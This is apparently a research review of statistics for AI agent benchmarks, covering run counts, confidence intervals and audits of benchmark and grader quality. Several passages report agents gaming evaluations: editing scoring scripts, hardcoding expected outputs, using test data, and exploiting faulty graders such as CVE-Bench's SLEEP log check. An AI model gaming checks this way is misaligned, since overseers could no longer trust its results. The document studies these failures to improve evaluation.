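An evaluator can calculate in advance how many runs are needed to compare two agents. Suppose each agent completes the full benchmark n times, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

To keep false alarms at 5%, the evaluator accepts a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But an observed difference can fall below the true one by chance. In 20% of cases, it falls short by more than 0.84 standard errors. To detect a true gain of δ in the other 80%, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

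δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) σ √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ².

The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point gain takes 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8 evaluations per agent, rounded up to nine. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 per agent, because halving the gain quadruples the number. For two agents on 500 tasks, that is 36,000 runs. If the standard deviation were only 0.7 points, eight evaluations per agent would be enough to detect a 1-point gain.

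The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this assumption and found a clear departure from it in only one of their 12 setups, but with ten scores per setup, their test could easily have missed others.

The more important limitation is that the formula treats the tasks as fixed. Nine evaluations can show that one agent is 2 points better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better on similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that includes both the tasks and the runs:

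number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the two agents. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each agent's score between runs of the same task, averaged across tasks, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs each agent gets per task. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the results don't vary between runs. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 tasks, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000, though many agent benchmarks have far fewer.

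The next table shows the results of both formulas for two agents that each score about 63.5% on 500 tasks, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points each. The calculations assume that Wang's rule of thumb holds for this pair.

| Runs per task | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time, these tasks | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time, similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 6.0 points |
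| 10 | 1.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 4.2 points |

When a benchmark is used to make a claim about similar tasks, increasing the runs per task from one to ten is worthwhile because it reduces uncertainty, but going from ten to a hundred hardly reduces it further. An evaluator who can do more than ten runs per task would do better to add new tasks.

### When part of a benchmark is enough

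Running a whole benchmark is expensive, so an evaluator may want to stop early. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, July 2026) tested how much of a benchmark an evaluator must run to decide which of two agents scores higher. Huang took completed results from four benchmarks and revealed them task by task in hundreds of random orders, as if the evaluation were still in progress.

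The decision rule at each stage was to declare a winner only if that winner led in at least 95% of bootstrap samples and the revealed tasks covered every group, such as every code repository. Otherwise, the comparison stayed open. Huang considered a share of the tasks sufficient if the rule produced few errors and left at most 25% of comparisons open.

| Benchmark | Agents compared | Share of tasks needed |
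|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 15% |
| τ-bench | 4 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | More than 95% |

The main obstacle was undecided comparisons. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the rule already kept wrong decisions within the limit, but it left 94% of comparisons undecided. The number of tasks needed depends on the agents' scores as well as the benchmark, since a large gap takes fewer tasks to detect than a small one. When Huang asked only whether one agent led by more than 5 points, 55% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite were enough, and 35% were enough for a lead of more than 10 points.

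The rule is also conservative near the end of a run, because the bootstrap treats the completed tasks as a sample from an unlimited supply, even though the few that remain can change the final result only slightly. On SWE-bench Lite, the rule left 27% of comparisons undecided with about 15 of 300 tasks still to run.

Starting with the cheapest tasks worked badly. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it led to wrong decisions and never covered the required groups. All these results concern agreement with the completed benchmark, not performance on new tasks.

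### Other methods

**Clustered standard errors.** Miller's method handles groups of related tasks with one formula. The evaluator subtracts the average score from every result, adds up the differences within each group and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of those squares, divided by the number of results:

SE = (1/n) √(Σ_groups (Σ_results (s − s̄))²)

Clustering by passage increased the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. The method is quick and works with paired differences, but it needs many groups. Qiu tested the equivalent bootstrap, which resamples whole repositories, on sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and never with one. When there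 are few repositories, earlier results from other agents can provide an estimate of ρ, the correlation between results in the same repository, for widening the interval. In Qiu's test, this restored the coverage to about 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend **Bayesian intervals** for small benchmarks. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a statement of which success rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally plausible at first, S successes and F failures give a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. Three successes in three runs give 40% to 99%, close to the Wilson interval. Their simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same distribution as the prior, but the Wilson method did about as well without a prior. The Bayesian approach is more useful for grouped tasks,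 where the evaluator can give each group its own success rate. Clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in their simulations of small grouped benchmarks.

**A hierarchical variance formula.** Milletarì and Kundu's framework, from November 2026, separates the two parts of the error for M tasks with N runs each:

variance of the average = τ²/M + q/(MN)

τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p). More runs reduce only the second term. They also derive the error of pass@k and pass^k. For a single task with a true success rate of 60%, an estimate of pass^5 from ten runs has a standard error of about 13 points, which is larger than the true value of 7.8%. The framework doesn't solve the problem of extreme results. If all the runs on a task succeed, its estimated error is zero, and Milletarì and Kundu still use Wald intervals to compare two models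 on individual tasks with 20 runs each.

The NIST guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), proposes *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the chance of success, p, from several factors at once. In a simple version, the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a distribution whose spread the model estimates. Such a model can also estimate each task's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes. It can include apps, themes and repositories, but the evaluator has to choose its form and check that it fits. For a plain average over several hundred unrelated tasks, task-level success rates and a standard error are enough.

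The choice of method can considerably change the reported uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### A model results sentence

A reader needs the number of tasks, the number of runs, the interval method and a statement of what the evaluator held fixed. For the Devstral-2 result, that could be:

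> Devstral-2 in nano-agent (temperature 0.2) solved an average of 63.5% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks over ten runs of each task. With the tasks, scaffold and test machines held fixed, the 95% interval is 62.7% to 64.3%, a t interval calculated from the ten overall scores. For similar tasks from the same 12 repositories, the 95% interval is 59.8% to 67.2%, a normal interval that treats tasks as independent.

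For a comparison, the sentence should give the interval for the difference:

> Agent A's solve rate on the 500 tasks was 5.0 percentage points higher than agent B's (95% interval 0.8 to 9.2). Each agent ran once on each task, with the same scaffold and machines. The interval is paired by task and treats the tasks as independent draws.

If a report includes the result of every run, other people can make paired comparisons with their own agents or recalculate the uncertainty interval under different assumptions.

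## What reviews of benchmarks found, and why safeguards are left out

Published agent benchmarks often lack even safeguards that take little effort. A 2025 review of ten popular benchmarks found that only one reported statistical uncertainty and only one reported the score of a trivial agent. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these omissions, but most are based on opinion.

### Ten benchmarks against one checklist

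Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. To find benchmarks that matter in practice, they searched model announcements and technical reports that eight AI companies issued between January 2024 and March 2025, then added benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences. This gave 78 benchmarks, of which they studied 17 that test agents. They based the checklist on good practice in those 17, faults other researchers had found, established advice on software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

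The checklist has 43 items in three parts:

- **Task validity** has ten items. For example, each run should start from a clean environment, the agent should have no access to the answers, and someone should have verified that each task can be solved.
- **Outcome validity** has 20 items, arranged by grading method, so only some of them apply to any one benchmark. A text-matching grader should reject a reply that lists every possible answer. A state comparison should also cover the parts of the environment that the agent was supposed to leave alone.
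- **Reporting** has 13 items, including public code, an honest account of known flaws, confidence intervals, and results for people and for trivial agents.

Zhu and colleagues then assessed ten of the 17 benchmarks, giving one point for each item that a benchmark met. These are the totals of their item scores:

| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 9 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 12 of 13 |
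| Cybench | 10 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 9 of 13 |
| GAIA | 6 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 13 |
| SWE-Lancer | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 13 |
| KernelBench | 8 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 13 |
| τ-bench | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 13 |
| OSWorld | 8 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 13 |
| BIRD | 6 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 13 |
| WebArena | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 13 |

Of the ten benchmarks, seven missed at least one item on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten on reporting. This standard is strict, and MLE-bench fails it on task validity only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer lost just two points on task validity, although an agent could get full marks without doing any of the jobs. The number of missed items is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a benchmark's scores are.

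In other places the review was too lenient. One item requires that agents cannot exploit the implementation to pass without doing the task. SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld all got that point, but less than a year later, Wang and colleagues' automated audit produced exploits that passed nearly every task on each of them. The classification of flaws is also debatable. An empty reply passes τ-bench's impossible tasks, and Zhu and colleagues use this as an example of a task-validity failure. But they gave τ-bench full marks for task validity and took the points off under outcome validity.

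KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, has the lowest outcome score. Its grader runs the agent's program and a reference program on random inputs and compares the results. The inputs vary in value but not in size or memory layout, so a program that fails on other layouts can pass. Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of programs and write extra tests, which people then checked. With these tests, the share of programs judged correct in an earlier study's collection fell by 31 percentage points.

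UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the version for benchmark builders to fill in, has no item on varied initial states or replayed recordings, so a benchmark with fixed initial states could meet all 43 items. One item requires a setup that "does not change over time", mainly to rule out live websites. The closest items to a defence against replay are a private test set and regular new tasks, which make old recordings less useful.

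### The repair of CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications through real vulnerabilities. Its grader checks whether the agent has achieved one of several goals, such as making the application unavailable, but two of these checks were faulty.

One flaw concerned an attack in which the agent slips a command into a database query. The command makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, so the agent can extract data by timing the responses. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. But the command could appear there without being executed, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. This inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

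Another goal was to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader only checked whether anything had contacted that server, and the agent could do this itself because it was on the same network. Trial runs exposed the fault because agents passed this part with suspicious consistency. Success rates fell by 10 points after the team removed the shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points and that cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The 33 appears to be the first figure rounded up. Zhu and at least one of these colleagues had also built CVE-Bench. The case is good evidence that builders can miss very large errors in their own graders, but weaker evidence for the checklist, because nobody tested whether an equally careful review without it would have found the same faults.

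### Ratings against the PRISM principles

D'Oro and colleagues rated ten benchmarks for agents that work from screenshots against the five PRISM principles behind their own benchmark, DigiWorld. The ten were AndroidWorld, OSWorld, VisualWebArena, WorkArena, REAL-bench, DigiData-Bench, WebVoyager, MobileWorld, OpenApps and MiniWoB++.

| Principle | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
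| Privileged verification | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Realistic environments | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrity-checked configurations | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Sandboxed execution | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Multifactorial variability | 1 | 4 | 5 |

None of the ten benchmarks met all five principles. They fell short most on the two principles about variation. Only OpenApps varied several features independently, and none automatically checked every configuration before the test. AndroidWorld came closest, fully meeting three principles and partly meeting the other two. It generates new names and dates for its tasks, but it doesn't separately vary an app's appearance and stored data.

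D'Oro and colleagues rated DigiWorld as the only benchmark to meet all five principles. They had designed it to do so, and they wrote both the principles and the rating rules, so the rating isn't independent evidence of its quality. However, they gave DigiData-Bench, which several of them had also built, a failing mark on four of the five principles.

Some of the ratings look too generous. D'Oro and colleagues gave OSWorld full marks for sandboxed execution, saying it doesn't rely on live internet access, but changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks. They also described MobileWorld as completely isolated from outside services, although their own replay experiment left out 40 of its tasks because they needed external cloud services. By their own rules, both benchmarks should have received "partly met" at most. These corrections would make existing benchmarks look slightly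 worse, so they don't undermine the general finding.

### How often papers report uncertainty

The largest survey of statistical practice, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers language-model benchmarks in general, including many that require only an answer. It reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

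That percentage is approximate. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across the questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its findings may not apply to the ones that appear most often in model announcements.

An older review, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), gives a somewhat better picture of well-known benchmarks. At least two reviewers scored each of 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria. For 14 of the benchmarks, the developers had neither evaluated a model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. For 17, they had not provided an easy way to reproduce the original results.

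| Review | Benchmarks | What counted | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | 24 well-known AI benchmarks | Repeated evaluations, or any measure of uncertainty | 42% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 10 popular agent benchmarks | A measure of statistical significance, such as a confidence interval | 10% |
| Bean and colleagues, 2025 | 445 language-model benchmarks | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |

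All three reviews found that most developers published scores without error bars. The percentages aren't evidence of a decline between 2024 and 2025, because the reviews covered different benchmarks and counted different things.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) report in *FLYAOC* that five of the best-known agent benchmarks, SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld, were published with single scores and no formal confidence intervals or significance tests. Zhu and colleagues also examined four of these, using the Verified version of SWE-bench, and their item scores agree. Only MLE-bench, of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues examined, had a measure of statistical significance. BrowserGym, a collection of web-agent tests, also came with uncertainty estimates.

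How well an interval applies to similar tasks depends on how the benchmark's tasks were selected. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks chose at least some of their tasks at random from a defined set, while 39.3% relied at least partly on material that was easy to get. Error bars on those benchmarks would account for chance, but not for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### What papers disclose about their runs

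A reader also needs to know how the developers ran the test. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) got the idea for *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* from two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. The scores came from different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which one to cite.

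In May 2026, they audited the papers behind eight agent benchmarks and four older tests of plain question answering or programming. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it disclosed five things:

- the exact version of the benchmark, its tasks and its grader
- the scaffold, tools, stopping rule and software environment
- the model settings and the number of attempts
- the cost
- the reasons for failed runs

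The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66, though the older ones were not scored on the second item. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified its software environment precisely enough to guarantee that others get the same one. Several gave only a name and tag, and a maintainer can later attach the same tag to different software.

The scaffold item, which only agent papers had to satisfy, raises the agent average in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, although they say it pulls the average down. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on that item, and without it their overall average would fall to 0.36.

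The audit was a small pilot in which one person scored every paper once. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, that person couldn't open the web version of the paper and relied on its abstract and code repository instead. MLE-bench scored only 0.30, although Zhu and colleagues, who cite specific sections of the paper, had given it 12 of 13 points for reporting. The two reviews used different criteria, but the missing text probably also lowered the score. The audit is better evidence of common omissions, such as cost, than of how individual benchmarks compare.

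### Does cost explain the neglect?

None of these reviews reports asking benchmark builders why they left out a safeguard. The explanations are therefore researchers' impressions, though some can be tested against data.

The usual explanation for missing error bars is cost. Zhang, Mei and colleagues point out that each task can require a long run, an external environment and paid access to a model. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that running one model on a full benchmark such as SWE-bench, WebArena or OSWorld costs thousands of dollars, but they don't give a source. They also think researchers sometimes test only part of a benchmark to save money, without disclosing it.

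The resources needed to run a benchmark repeatedly vary widely. FLYAOC (Zhang, Mei and colleagues) is a benchmark in which agents search scientific papers for facts about 100 fruit-fly genes. With GPT-5-mini and 16 papers per gene, its single-agent setup cost about $0.85 per gene, so a full round cost about $85 and ten rounds would cost about $850. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents try to improve published scientific models on 25 tasks. Each run had eight high-end processors for up to 12 hours, or 96 processor-hours. Running every task once takes up to 2,400 processor-hours per agent, and ten rounds would take up to 24,000.

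Cost is a good reason not to repeat such runs, but it doesn't explain why papers lack error bars altogether. An interval for similar tasks needs only one run per task. Zhang, Mei and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the 100 genes from saved results, without running an agent again. They say these intervals reflect the choice of genes, not the variation between repeated runs.

Trivial agents are an even better test of the cost explanation, because an agent that does nothing makes no model calls and finishes almost at once. If money were the main obstacle, benchmark papers should include this check more often than expensive ones. But of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, only GAIA got the point for it, and its "trivial agent" was a search engine. The other developers may have run such a check without reporting it, but τ-bench and WebArena would probably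 not have been released as they were if anyone had acted on the result.

### The work of varying and protecting a test

The amount of work required is a more convincing explanation for missing variation. D'Oro and colleagues wrote 15 apps by hand, along with the programs that check millions of configurations. They found no such automatic check in any of the other ten benchmarks. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the work deters people.

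Zhong and colleagues describe how to make existing tests safe to use with agents. In a pilot, they gave agents 12 tasks from five published scientific benchmarks, with the original code and data. The agents gamed the evaluation on five of the 12 tasks. They reported results only for favourable parts of the test set, used test data to choose a model, changed the scoring script, or wrote the expected outputs into the program.

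The researchers then rebuilt the setup, starting by reproducing each benchmark's published result. This often took more than rerunning the code. Three benchmarks lacked a necessary training program, and two others had no separate data for choosing between models. The researchers also fixed the data split and hid the test set from the agent. A second agent scored the submissions, and a third looked for misconduct. Two people rechecked every task.

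After these changes, the auditing agents flagged no gaming in any run. That is encouraging, but the final tasks differed from the pilot tasks and the researchers changed many things at once, so the result can't show which safeguard was responsible or whether a cheaper version would have worked.

Some builders may also avoid variation because they want every agent to take the same test. Reuel and colleagues warn that dynamic benchmarks make results harder to compare. They left the choice between dynamic and static tests out of their 46 criteria, along with other design decisions that depend on context or are hard to verify. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also favors an unchanging setup. This explanation of builders' motives is inferred from the two checklists, not from data on what builders think. Using the same random seeds for every agent resolves most of the conflict between variation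 and comparability, but builders would not learn this from either checklist.

### Leaderboards, single runs and reviewers

Leaderboards usually rank agents by a single number, and many people suspect that this discourages careful reporting. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the median standard deviation of an agent's score between evaluations was 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer who runs five evaluations and publishes the best score can expect it to exceed the agent's true average by about 1.7 points. With ten evaluations, the expected gain is about 2.3 points. A developer who publishes an average would then rank below an equally good competitor who publishes its best score.

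This shows that selective reporting would benefit developers, not that they do it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi similarly suspect that academic authors leave out costs because the figures would make their results look expensive, but they call this speculation. They found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements.

Single runs may also be a habit from older tests. According to Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the original SWE-bench paper used the model's most likely output at each step and generated one repair per problem. AgentBench also used temperature zero with one attempt per task. Researchers may have seen no reason for a second run because they expected these settings to produce identical results, but that is a guess. Bjarnason and colleagues' results show that this expectation is wrong for agents. Some researchers do repeat runs, and D'Oro and colleagues describe three per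 configuration as typical for agents that operate apps.

Reuel and colleagues assume that weak benchmarks come from well-meaning developers who don't know what a good one requires. Several of their criteria were indeed rarely met. For example, only three of the 24 benchmarks displayed whether the latest version of their code had passed its automatic tests. But developers could equally know about such practices and consider them unimportant.

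Weak demands from reviewers are another possible cause. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a checklist for authors that includes a question about error bars and statistical significance, so reviewers have a formal basis for asking about them. The completed checklist in the FLYAOC paper explains which intervals the authors calculated and what those intervals leave out. Bean and colleagues' survey included NeurIPS papers, but it can't show whether the checklist made a difference, because it doesn't break down statistical practice by conference or compare papers from before and after the question was introduced.

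Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi doubt that stricter peer review would help much, because reviewers can't check details that nobody recorded. They would prefer that the test software save those details automatically. To show that this is feasible, they wrote additions of about 30 lines each for two open-source agent programs. The additions save a file describing the run when it ends. A leaderboard could require such a file with every submission without waiting for conferences to change their rules. This seems more practical than relying on authors to remember every setting, though Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi haven't tested whether people would adopt it.

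### The precedent in reinforcement learning

Researchers who trained programs to play games faced both problems before agent benchmarks existed. D'Oro and colleagues cite work from 2018 on *overfitting* in deep reinforcement learning, where a program does well in the environments it trained on but poorly in new ones. They also cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, which showed that average scores on a handful of Atari games, published without proper error estimates, gave unreliable rankings.

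Agarwal and colleagues proposed bootstrap intervals as a remedy, and their software library, *rliable*, made these easier to calculate. D'Oro and colleagues adapted the method for agents and named their paper after the earlier one. The tools have clearly spread, but D'Oro and colleagues don't count how many reinforcement-learning papers use them, so they offer no evidence on whether ordinary practice improved after either warning.

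Sticky actions, which randomly repeat an agent's actions to keep memorized Atari moves from working, suggest that change can be slow. They are now the default, but the Farama Foundation says the older setup without them is still the most popular. A safer default doesn't help much if people keep the old setting to compare their results with earlier papers.

An Atari game calculates its own score, but an agent benchmark often needs a separate grader for each task, and that grader can be wrong. Better statistics alone would have helped with most of the problem that Agarwal and colleagues described, but they would not have corrected the 33-point error in CVE-Bench.

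### When a simpler test is enough

Large differences don't need elaborate statistics. Zhang, Mei and colleagues note that the early agent benchmarks mostly emphasized wide gaps in ability and kinds of failure rather than narrow wins of one agent over another. If two agents each attempt OSWorld's 369 tasks once, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is largest when both score near 50%. Even then, the 95% margin is about 7 points if an evaluator ignores that both agents attempted the same tasks, so a 30-point gap would be clear without any calculation.

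This defence weakens as the leading agents' scores get closer. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which inadequate tests on SWE-bench Verified let some wrong repairs pass. The errors raised scores by only about 2%, but they made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

A wide gap between agents' scores also doesn't protect against a faulty grader. The errors in τ-bench's airline tasks, KernelBench and CVE-Bench each changed scores by more than 30 points. An agent that happens to use such a flaw can overtake one that doesn't, though the ranking would survive if the flaw raised every agent's score equally. Even when a large gap justifies skipping repeated runs, the grader still needs to be checked.

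Some claims are also less certain than they look. Zhong and colleagues report that the best of their four agents improved on the published result in all 20 scientific benchmarks, by between 1.1% and 64.4%. Picking the best of four favours a positive result. If chance alone made each agent equally likely to score slightly above or slightly below the published result, at least one of four independent attempts would still come out ahead 94% of the time. The largest gains are far too big to be explained this way, but the smallest might not appear again if the runs were repeated. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that runs vary and don't treat their averages as a ranking of the agents.

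A fixed test without error bars is also useful for debugging. A developer who has just changed a scaffold wants to know whether the agent still opens the payment app, finds Alice and presses "Send". Starting from the same screen each time makes it easier to trace a failure to the change, and a few quick runs can reveal a serious fault. Varied configurations would make debugging slower and more confusing. The developer would need a different test before publishing a success rate or deciding that the new scaffold is two points better than the old one.
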